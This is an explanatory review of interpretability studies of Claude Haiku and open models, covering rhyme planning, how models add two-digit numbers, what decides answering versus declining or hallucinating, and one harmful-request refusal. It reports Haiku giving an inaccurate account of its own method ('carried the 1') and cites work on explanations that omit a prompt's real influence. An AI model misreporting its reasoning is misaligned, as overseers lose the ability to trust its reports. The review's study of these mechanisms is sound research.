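None of these researchers intervened in Haiku, so their negative results don't contradict the claim that it planned the carrot couplet. A small Gemma model that improvises on the same prompt is solving the problem in a different way from Haiku. Jacopin says the same about his own results, which he describes as a boundary condition, not a refutation.

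Results from open models count against treating the couplet as typical of language models. In most of these models, researchers have found rhyme information that the model uses as it writes, but not a word chosen beforehand. Anthropic presents the couplet as "powerful evidence" that models may think on much longer horizons than a single word. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku's horizon was the end of the next line.

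In later work that did not use a transcoder, Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui found that larger Gemma models also use the line break. This makes it less likely that Haiku's reliance on the line break is a product of Anthropic's tools.

Maar and colleagues object that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a single closed model. The 25-poem trial partly addresses this objection for injected words, but not for words that Haiku picks itself. To address it for those words, Anthropic would have to take a random sample of poems, set the features for any planned words it finds at the line break to zero rather than a negative value, and count how often the line changes.

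## How does the model add two-digit numbers?

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95 without writing out any steps. In this format it correctly answers all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that Haiku estimates the size of the answer along one path, finds its exact last digit along another, and combines the two. In their view, it neither memorised the answers nor uses the column method taught in schools, which adds the ones, carries a 1 if necessary and then adds the tens. Their experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but much weaker evidence that Haiku doesn't carry. This matters because Haiku's own explanation of its method includes carrying.

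### Two paths to 95

On the rough path, features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds features for "the sum is near 92". The numbers in these labels don't match exactly because each label describes a range.

Another path uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 activate "add something ending in 9", which activates a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". That feature then activates features for "the sum ends in 5". A third path, of moderate precision, also helps estimate the sum's size. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

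Combining a rough estimate with the last digit works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough path places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The tens digits alone don't give a good enough estimate, since a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties could make anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. In the column method, the carried 1 rules out 85. In the graph, the rough path has to rule it out, and it can because its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 59, not just to numbers in the thirties and fifties.

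### Why Haiku needs a lookup step

To see what each feature does, Ameisen and colleagues drew "operand plots", which are grids with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. Each of a grid's 10,000 squares shows how active the feature is at the equals sign for one sum. A diagonal band means the feature responds to a range of totals. Evenly spaced stripes mean it responds to the last digit of one number, and a lattice of separate points means it responds to the last digits of both.

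These plots exposed labelling mistakes, including one about the 6+9 feature. The researchers had first labelled it "sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 usually came next. But the feature responds to 36+59 and not to 37+58, although both sums equal 95.

A feature for all sums ending in 5 must respond to both, and no feature can do this in one step from the two numbers. Before the threshold applies, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number, a contribution from the second and a constant:

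$$f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

For any four numbers, it follows that

$$f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)$$

because both sides add up the same contributions. Let $c$ include the threshold, so that the feature is active whenever $f$ is positive. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Applied to last digits, it means that a feature active for 6+9 and 7+8 must also be active for 6+8 or 7+9. Those make 14 and 16, so the feature would respond to a sum that doesn't end in 5.

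A feature that responds only to 6+9 avoids the problem. Suppose, using made-up values, that a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the feature's threshold is 1.5. The feature then activates only when both are present. A later feature can combine the signals from 6+9, 7+8 and the other pairs whose sums end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs "lookup table" features because they work like entries in an addition table.

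According to Ameisen and colleagues, the constraint applies to Haiku's own neurons as well as to the transcoder's features, because both respond to a sum of their inputs. This is good reason to think Haiku has some intermediate step between the two numbers and their total, but it doesn't show that the step consists of pairs of digits.

### Suppressing each part of the sum

Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to −1 times its normal value and recorded what changed.

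| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 | Haiku confidently answers 98 |
| Last digit of 59 | Haiku answers 91 |
| 6+9 lookup | Answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | Answers spread over a wider range |
| Rough size of either number | The rough path weakens, and the last-digit path does not |

Suppressing either last digit shut down the whole last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Haiku still got the tens digit right but got the last digit wrong, as the graph predicts. The claim that the last-digit path has a separate role has therefore been tested against the model's output. For the reverse experiment, on rough size, the researchers describe effects only on other features, which is weaker support.

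The particular wrong answers are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 ends in the digit Haiku would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should make Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. They say that such "numerology must be taken with a grain of salt". The graph predicts only that the last digit will be wrong. A setting of −1 also pushes in the opposite direction, which may happen to favour some other digit.

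The lookup result fits the graph better. Without the 6+9 signal, Haiku's estimate was still accurate to within a few units, which is about what the rougher paths should supply.

### The same feature in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6+9 feature is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five features from the graphs for plain sums. It also contains features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0.

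When the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with one for 9+9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the 98 in the plain sum, because 9+9 ends in 8, the digit the swap should produce. Suppressing the 6+9 feature also changed the prediction. The feature's direct effect on the output was weak, and most of its influence passed through the later features for sums, which matches the graph.

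The feature is active in other unexpected places, such as a table of astronomical observations in which a period starts at minute 6 and lasts 38 or 39 minutes, and Haiku has to predict that it ends at minute 45. The evidence here is only that the feature is active where adding 6 and 9 would help. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how Haiku recognises that any of these texts call for addition.

Other researchers have found similar reuse without a transcoder. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity from the month question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Copying activity from 6+8 into a month question made it answer "February".

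Lindsey and colleagues also claim that Haiku can use a lookup feature for an intermediate result. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku answers 27. In the graph, the 4+5 features push Haiku toward saying "9", but features that respond to the type of expression also direct the 9 into the multiplication. They report no intervention on this prompt, so the claim rests on the graph alone, which they describe only as "suggestive" of a general strategy. They could test the claim as they tested the citation, by replacing the 4+5 features with features for 4+4. If the claim is right, Haiku should then answer 24.

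### From one sum to all of them

To find out how Haiku adds in general, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between features, the part of a connection that stays the same from prompt to prompt. Virtual weights are usually hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have a large weight between them but are never active together.

Addition is narrow enough to avoid much of this problem. The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections could be understood from the operand plots. Features for single numbers fed into lookup features, which fed into features for sums. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" received input from lookup features for pairs such as 6+9 and 7+8, as the parallelogram constraint would suggest. Almost no feature represented the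 complete answer until the last layers, which is evidence that Haiku has not simply memorised whole sums.

This analysis shows that 36+59 is not an unusual case chosen because its graph is tidy. But the weights belong to the transcoder, and Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues describe interventions on only one plain sum and one citation. For the other 9,999 sums, the account is still an interpretation of the substitute model.

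### "Carried the 1"

After Haiku answered 95 in a conversation, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same set of features as in the plain sum. They conclude that Haiku lacks "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add. In their view, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

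Part of Haiku's reply fits the graph, since the lookup feature combines 6 and 9. The reply is at least incomplete, because it leaves out the rough path. It is false if Haiku didn't carry, but a graph can't rule out a carrying step, which could be in the error nodes, among the pruned nodes or inside a feature with another label.

The interventions are evidence against a carry that passes through these particular features. If the carried 1 came from the last-digit path, suppressing that path should have disturbed the tens digit, but the tens digit stayed at 9 and the "near 92" features hardly changed. When the researchers suppressed the 6+9 feature, the answers spread over a range of only about 5, which is too narrow to include both 85 and 95.

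The wrong answers don't show whether Haiku takes its carry from the lookup feature or works it out on a separate path. If Haiku answered 98 because it was in effect adding 39 and 59, the column method would give the same answer, because 9+9 carries just as 6+9 does. The swap in the journal citation has the same limitation. Replacing the 6+9 feature with one for 1+4 would be more informative, because both sums end in 5 but only 6+9 carries. The answer should fall to 85 if the carry comes from the lookup feature and stay at 95 if the paths are separate.

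Carrying also need not be a distinct step. The rough path has to tell 85 from 95, so it must contain the information that a carried 1 would supply. Research on longer sums, which models write out over several tokens, suggests that carries can be a matter of degree:

- *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses probes to look for a "carry potential", a continuous quantity that builds up from the digits. It treats answers with a digit that is off by one as signs of a wrong internal carry.
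- Errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise pushes a hidden carry signal over a boundary, according to research by Wen and colleagues that *Close enough?* (2026) summarises.
- *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that leading models often carry when a column adds up to 9, or fail to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors and misaligned digits together make up 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1.

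We would expect a model that estimates whether to carry to make mistakes at the boundary. These mistakes don't show what Haiku does when it produces 95 as a single token, but they make estimating the size and carrying seem less like opposing explanations.

Carries are hard to find even when researchers look for them. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an experiment that seemed to locate a carry in a model's middle layers. Its creators think the experiment probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, because the carry and the tens digit always changed together in their test pairs. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites earlier studies that reported parts of other models routing or propagating carries.

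Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's written explanation with the graph for its answer, but they don't report tracing how Haiku produced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that a model explains an answer in a separate computation, which may or may not draw on whatever caused the answer. The explanation's text can't show whether it does. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, telling three models that an expert favoured a wrong option made them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. For three of the four models whose explanations were tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

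Haiku's reply may well be another explanation of this kind. A reasonable guess is that Haiku got it by imitating its training text, but no experiment supports this. Eftekharizadeh also argues that when a test fails to find a causal link, researchers may conclude only that the link is "not established". By the same reasoning, not finding a carry step does not show that Haiku lacks one.

### Heuristics, clocks and digits

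Researchers who studied addition in open models have described it differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that about 200 neurons per layer are enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic, and that most of these follow simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Each rule makes the right answer slightly more likely, and no single rule determines it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

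Researchers tested this by setting neurons to zero, not to negative values as in the Haiku study. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the sums that the rule covers, and by less on other sums.

This closely matches the account of Haiku, which also has features for ranges of totals and for last digits. Ameisen and colleagues also describe the lookup features and the connections between the rules, and use the term "graph of heuristics".

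Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. The helix they found in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B is a line combined with circles of several periods:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]^T$$

The circles have periods $T_i$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the values in the residual stream. Each circle works like a clock face, and the model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which gives 5 as the last digit of the sum. On the circle of period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this circle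 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an imprecise reading gives only the approximate size of the sum.

This "Clock" account has counterparts to both of Haiku's paths. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real activity for a number with the fitted helix, the helix recovered about 86% as much of the correct answer's score as the real activity did. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum, and they accept that the Clock may be one method among several. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. They also found features in Haiku that periods can't describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

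The heuristics and the Clock largely describe the same process at different levels, as Feucht and colleagues showed in Llama. They traced its additions to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting these to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Individual neurons look like heuristics. For example, one responds when the first number is a multiple of five and the second is one more than a multiple of five. But the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to an arrow that points to the answer on a clock face. Removing only the two neurons for odd and even totals shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers, a milder version of the blurring in Haiku.

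It is still disputed whether Haiku adds one-digit numbers with a table, which stores each pair of digits separately, or a clock, which handles all pairs by one rule. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers". The lookup features could be entries in a real table, or they could be parts of a clock that the transcoder has split into separate features, as the Neuronpedia review would suggest. Swapping 6+9 for 9+9 can't distinguish the two, because it could either select another table entry or change the clock's reading from 5 to 8. The parallelogram constraint doesn't settle the matter for every model either, because its proof doesn't apply to Llama's neurons, which multiply two sums together instead of responding to one.

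Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, offer a more direct alternative to the rough path. They found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in several open models. For example, Llama 3 8B correctly gives 578 for 347+231. When they replaced the activity of its ones neurons with the activity recorded on 261+512, which equals 773, the answer changed to 573. Such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of additions when applied to the ones neurons, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

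If Haiku worked this way, it would compute the 9 in 95 as a digit rather than infer it from the size of the sum. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different models. Baeumel and colleagues also designed these swaps around sums without carrying, whereas 36+59 requires a carry.

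## What decides whether the model answers, declines or makes something up?

When users ask Haiku about people it learned little or nothing about, it may decline to answer or state something false as if it were true, which researchers call hallucination. Lindsey and colleagues propose that Haiku declines by default, and answers only when features for familiar people or topics suppress that default. They attribute at least some hallucinations to a "misfire", in which these features are active although Haiku lacks the answer. Their interventions show that strong changes to these features can switch Haiku between answering and declining. It is much less certain that the features determine whether Haiku answers at their normal strength, and the account of hallucination is based on a single wrong answer.

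The researchers first gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Batkin is fictitious, but Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Training a model to predict text encourages this kind of guess, because such a sentence usually goes on to name a sport. When the researchers then asked which sport Batkin plays in a dialogue between a user and an assistant, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. Developers train models not to guess when responding as an assistant, so the researchers looked for a mechanism that stops Haiku from guessing.

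### The proposed circuit

In the graph for the first word of the apology, two groups of features compete. Sports features push Haiku towards naming a sport, and "can't answer" features push it towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are active in text where an assistant corrects a user's premise or says that it lacks information. They receive input from features that are active in user-assistant dialogues generally, and from "unknown name" features, which respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to a feature for first names.

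When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. In the graph, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when someone asks the assistant about things it probably knows. All of these features suppress the "can't answer" features.

The claim that declining is the default is inferred from edges in the attribution graph that run from the general dialogue features to "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues don't report suppressing the dialogue features on the Batkin prompt to see whether the apology disappears. The pickleball answer shows that the dialogue format changes what Haiku does, but it doesn't show which features are responsible. Anthropic is less careful in its public summary, which describes a circuit that makes Haiku say it has too little information to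 answer "any given question".

The features labeled "unknown name" are active on last names in general. The researchers chose the label based on the features' role in the circuit, so the graph can't serve as independent evidence that the label is right.

### Switching between answering and declining

Lindsey and colleagues changed each of the three groups on both prompts. The table gives the strength of each change as a multiple of the features' usual activation, along with some of the most likely outputs.

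| Question about | Change | Likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" (the start of an apology) 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5 | chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10 | chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20 | chess 88%, soccer 2%, "I" 1% |
| Jordan | None | basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20 | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
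| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20 | an opening that leads to "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" or "Underspecified" 91%, "No" 5% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20 | basketball 99% |

The best evidence for the circuit comes from promoting "known answer" on the Batkin prompt. These features aren't specific to sport, so if they only suppress the apology, the sports features should determine the output and Haiku should name a sport. Haiku did name a sport, and the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features both fell to about a third of their usual level or less. The claim that "known answer" features can let Haiku answer is therefore output-tested.

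Chess had a probability of 0.01% before any change, but it was the top answer in all three experiments on Batkin. The choice of sport is evidently not random, but Lindsey and colleagues don't explain it.

The results for Jordan fit less well. Suppressing "known answer" should let the "can't answer" features activate and produce the usual apology. Haiku stopped giving the right answer, and two of its top outputs, "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", suggest uncertainty. But "Playoffs" doesn't, and the "I" that opens an apology is missing from the top outputs. With suppression as strong as −20, the loss of the right answer is weak evidence that Haiku normally relies on these features.

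Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt produced the clearest failure. According to the graph, these features promote "can't answer", but at +20 the "can't answer" features stayed at 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku still answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues write that steering the "unknown name" features breaks the model before it produces a refusal. Suppressing them on the Batkin prompt, however, cut "can't answer" to 7%.

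One possible explanation, based on the circuit, is that the "known answer" features, which remained fully active on the Jordan prompt, suppressed "can't answer". The researchers could have tested this by setting "known answer" to zero while activating "unknown name", but they report no such experiment.

These strengths are all high, at 5 to 20 times the usual activation, compared with 2 times for the Texas swap. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this. They conclude that the features and connections they found "capture only a part of the story" and refer readers to the problem of mechanistic faithfulness. The experiments show that these features can control whether Haiku answers, but not how much they contribute when nobody intervenes.

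### A graded effect for Josh Batson

The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study. Haiku responded with an apology, writing that it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with none of the "known answer" features active.

Steering the "known answer" features at +5 made Haiku write that Batson is a researcher with several papers, but that it could not confidently cite a title. At +15, Haiku called him an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle", about ethics in business. Stronger steering therefore led Haiku to make things up more confidently, as expected from the circuit.

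At +5, Haiku still declined to name a paper, even though the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features had almost disappeared. It declined partway through its reply instead of at the start, so other features may have taken over by then. Either way, suppressing "can't answer" at the start wasn't enough to make Haiku give a title.

### The wrong paper for Andrej Karpathy

In these experiments, the researchers intervened to make Haiku give made-up answers. They also studied an error Haiku made without intervention. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write.

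Lindsey and colleagues focused more on why Haiku didn't decline than on why it chose that title. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active. They hypothesise that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the apology even though Haiku did not have the answer. When they suppressed the features at −5 and −10, "unknown name" and "can't answer" became more active, and Haiku eventually declined.

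This intervention changed the output in the predicted direction, but it can't show that the features had misfired, meaning that they were active when they should not have been. Suppressing them also stopped Haiku from giving its correct answer about Jordan. Since suppression disrupts right answers as well as wrong ones, the refusal about Karpathy doesn't show that the features had misfired in that case.

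The full answers also fit poorly with an account in which Haiku recognises the name but lacks the answer. After naming the wrong paper, Haiku added that its main authors were other people. It then named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. Haiku could therefore recall a correct answer, but it gave a wrong one first.

The refusal also differs from the one about Batson. Haiku wrote that Karpathy had published numerous influential papers and asked the user which field they meant, rather than saying it didn't know.

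In the researchers' diagrams, the "known answer" features reach 28% of their level for Jordan when Haiku is asked about Batkin, and no more than 16% when it is asked about Karpathy. Yet Haiku declines to answer about Batkin and answers about Karpathy. If the diagrams use the same scale, the "known answer" features can't by themselves explain why Haiku answered about Karpathy. The "unknown name" features fit the two responses better, since they are strong for Batkin and weak for Karpathy. Something other than the "known answer" features may be keeping them weak for Karpathy.

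A better test would use many questions about people whose names Haiku recognises, some of which it answers correctly and some wrongly. Researchers could set the "known answer" features to zero and count how often Haiku then declines. If these features cause wrong answers in general, Haiku should decline many of the questions it had got wrong. The number of questions it had got right but now declines would show whether the features track knowledge or only familiarity.

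### How far one error can explain hallucination

Other research gives good evidence that a model can recognise a name without having reliable facts about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A simple classifier could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly using the activity of even the smallest model. But when Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes, the models got all five right for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. A more lenient grader raised these counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly, then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

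This makes the hypothesis about Karpathy plausible, because a model can find a name familiar without knowing much about the person. However, the same models declined only twice in 2,520 answers, even though a third of the questions were about invented athletes and the models distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones internally. So not every chat model has a default refusal like the one proposed for Haiku.

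If recognition triggers answers that knowledge can't support, hallucinations should be common for things a model recognizes but knows little about. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) found this pattern when it tested models on invented businesses and events in real places. Models refused less and hallucinated more when the place was moderately common in text. *HalluLens* suggests that such places lie near the boundary of what the models know.

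Yet unfamiliarity explains only some hallucinations. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, they might describe someone who could be Einstein or Fermi, then add that the person did not formulate special relativity. Eight configurations of leading models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases. The models made many of these errors even though they gave the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. Hu and colleagues think a common association, such as Einstein with relativity, can outweigh the information in the prompt.

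Haiku's answer about Karpathy could be this kind of error, since the paper it named is one of the best known in his field. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates confabulation, where the model lacks the information, from "semantic illusion", where it gives a wrong answer although it can answer the same question correctly. Batkin and the invented "Batson Principle" are cases of confabulation. The Karpathy answer looks more like a semantic illusion, because Haiku produced a correct title moments later.

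The kind of question may also matter. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that models hallucinate more when a simple rule leads from the subject to a plausible answer. For instance, a model could use such a rule to name a plausible constellation for an invented star. A circuit that responds only to whether a name is familiar would not distinguish these questions from others.

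The Karpathy case shows that recognition can cause a hallucination, but a single case can't show how often this happens. It also may not be a clean example of missing knowledge.

### Entity-recognition features in other models

Before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models, using sparse autoencoders (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

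Some features responded almost exclusively to known entities and others almost exclusively to unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The pair also distinguished the film "12 Angry Men" from the non-existent "20 Angry Men". When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

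These results agree with the Haiku study on the main point, that features for familiarity can push a model towards answering or declining. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on Gemma before its chat training, yet the features also changed how the chat model declined questions. So chat training probably reused an existing way of recognising names.

The Gemma study also found that the unknown-entity feature reduces how much attention the later heads that normally retrieve facts about a name give to it. If Haiku works similarly, its graphs would not show this part of the decision, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

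### Testing the features at normal strength

Ferrando and colleagues also used strong interventions, adding a vector with about twice the norm of the residual stream. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) checked whether the Gemma features still matter at the values they reach on ordinary questions.

They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. Gemma declined 79% of them, up from 33%, which confirms that the feature can control refusals. They then set the feature to a high but normal value, at the last token of the name, for another 400 questions. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Refusals rose by 12 points when they used the value reached by the published steering, which was nearly four times the highest they had seen without intervention. This rise was smaller than in the first experiment partly because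 they changed only one token.

Che and Li also paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown entities. Gemma declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question to the known one reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying it in the other direction removed 7%. Doing the same with the known-entity feature reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

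Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the known-entity feature's value from that question into the one with the rare name did not improve accuracy. Copying the model's entire state at the same point recovered almost all of the gain, so the useful information was in that state but not in this feature.

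Familiarity with a name can still affect refusals at normal strength, even when a single feature accounts for little. Che and Li also tested broader directions, calculated from the average difference between the model's activity on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along such a direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%.

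The tests may also understate the effect of the published features, because they changed only one layer and one token. Ferrando and colleagues had removed the unknown-entity direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream, which greatly reduced refusals. Che and Li studied a separate direction for refusing instructions. Refusals fell by 5 points when they removed it at one site and by 45 points when they removed it everywhere.

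The Haiku interventions changed groups of features across several layers, so they may involve more of the mechanism than a single Gemma feature. But Lindsey and colleagues don't report an equivalent test with the features at their normal values. They could copy the "known answer" activations from the Jordan prompt to the Batkin prompt without multiplying them, then do the reverse. Until someone runs this test, the Gemma results are a good reason not to treat the strong interventions as evidence of what usually decides Haiku's answer.

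### Why control doesn't give calibration

A mechanism that decides when to decline would be useful if developers could adjust it to prevent hallucinations. The adjustment would have to improve calibration, so that the model declines the questions it would get wrong and still answers the ones it would get right, rather than just declining more often.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tried to improve calibration in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model much larger than Gemma 2 2B. A single feature distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well, but steering it had no effect on calibration. Suppressing 200 features had a large effect compared with suppressing random sets of the same size. This looked like success until Vicentino had another model check the answers about known entities and found that the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, while the share of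 correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%.

The comparison with random sets showed that the chosen features had a distinctive effect, but not that it was the effect the researcher hoped for. Vicentino concludes that the intervention was a way to induce hallucinations. The starting accuracy of 8% is very low for entities that the model supposedly knows, so we can learn little from the experiment about a model that usually answers questions about them correctly. It does show why researchers need to check whether a model's answers are true as well as how often it declines.

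*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer onwards, a classifier could separate real entities from fake ones perfectly. Yet adding the average difference between the two made the model decline less often, and amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change its refusals. A direction chosen for detecting fake entities was almost at right angles to one for producing refusals. Rotating the first by 15 degrees towards the second worked better. Gemma then declined 73% and 60% of questions in two sets about fake entities, and wrongly declined 1.8% of questions about real ones.

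*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that steering can suppress a model's refusals as easily as it can induce them, and that a model which declines whenever a name is unfamiliar will decline more questions about obscure but real people.

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report that steering models along certain directions changes how they respond to questions about unknown entities, with little disruption to their other behaviour. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues present a way to train the benefits of such steering into the model, so that it needs no intervention while running. Developers may therefore be able to use a model's internal signs of familiarity to reduce hallucinations, even if amplifying one feature doesn't reduce them.

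## What the evidence shows about refusing harmful requests

Haiku also refuses some requests that it has the information to fulfil, because Anthropic trained it to refuse those that could cause harm. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such refusal, then looked for features that recur across many others. They propose that features for a specific hazard activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to the refusal. Their interventions support this account for one prompt, but their evidence for other requests comes only from graphs and feature connections. Nobody has tested their explanation of how training produced this mechanism.

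### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Haiku refused a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. It would advertise either product alone, so the refusal depends on the combination, which the prompt does not describe as dangerous.

Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers drew the graph for the word "I". In the graph, features for "bleach" and "ammonia" lead to features for the dangers of mixing them. These danger features, together with features for a dialogue between a user and an assistant, lead to the "harmful request" features. Those lead to features for an assistant that should refuse, which lead to features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. The boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy.

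In this graph, the dialogue and refusal features suppress another group of features that is active when an assistant warns a user. Lindsey and colleagues guess that finetuning pushed Haiku so strongly towards its standard apology that it gives the apology in place of a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

The danger is unstated, but Haiku may recall it rather than work it out, because advice against mixing these products is common. It may recall that Dallas is in Texas in much the same way.

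Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed three groups of features, one at a time:

- Without the features for the dangers of mixing, Haiku complied at first and added a warning later. The researchers attribute the warning to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply, where they had not suppressed anything.
- Without the "harmful request" features, Haiku did not refuse immediately, but it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement.
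- Without the dialogue features, Haiku opened with a warning instead of its usual apology.

These responses fit the graph. Suppressing the hazard features removed both the refusal and the initial warning, while suppressing the "harmful request" features removed only the refusal. This suggests that knowledge of the danger can influence the reply by more than one route. When the dialogue features were suppressed, Haiku produced a warning that those features inhibit in the graph, which is hard to explain as general damage to the model.

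The researchers have therefore checked Haiku's output to test whether these groups can control its response, but only on one prompt and with one reply per experiment. They again set features to negative multiples of their normal values, so the results don't show how much the refusal depends on those features at normal strength. They also don't report adding the "harmful request" features to a harmless prompt. They could copy the features' activations, without multiplying them, into the request for an advertisement for bleach alone. If these features are enough to cause a refusal, Haiku should then decline.

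### Connections averaged over many contexts

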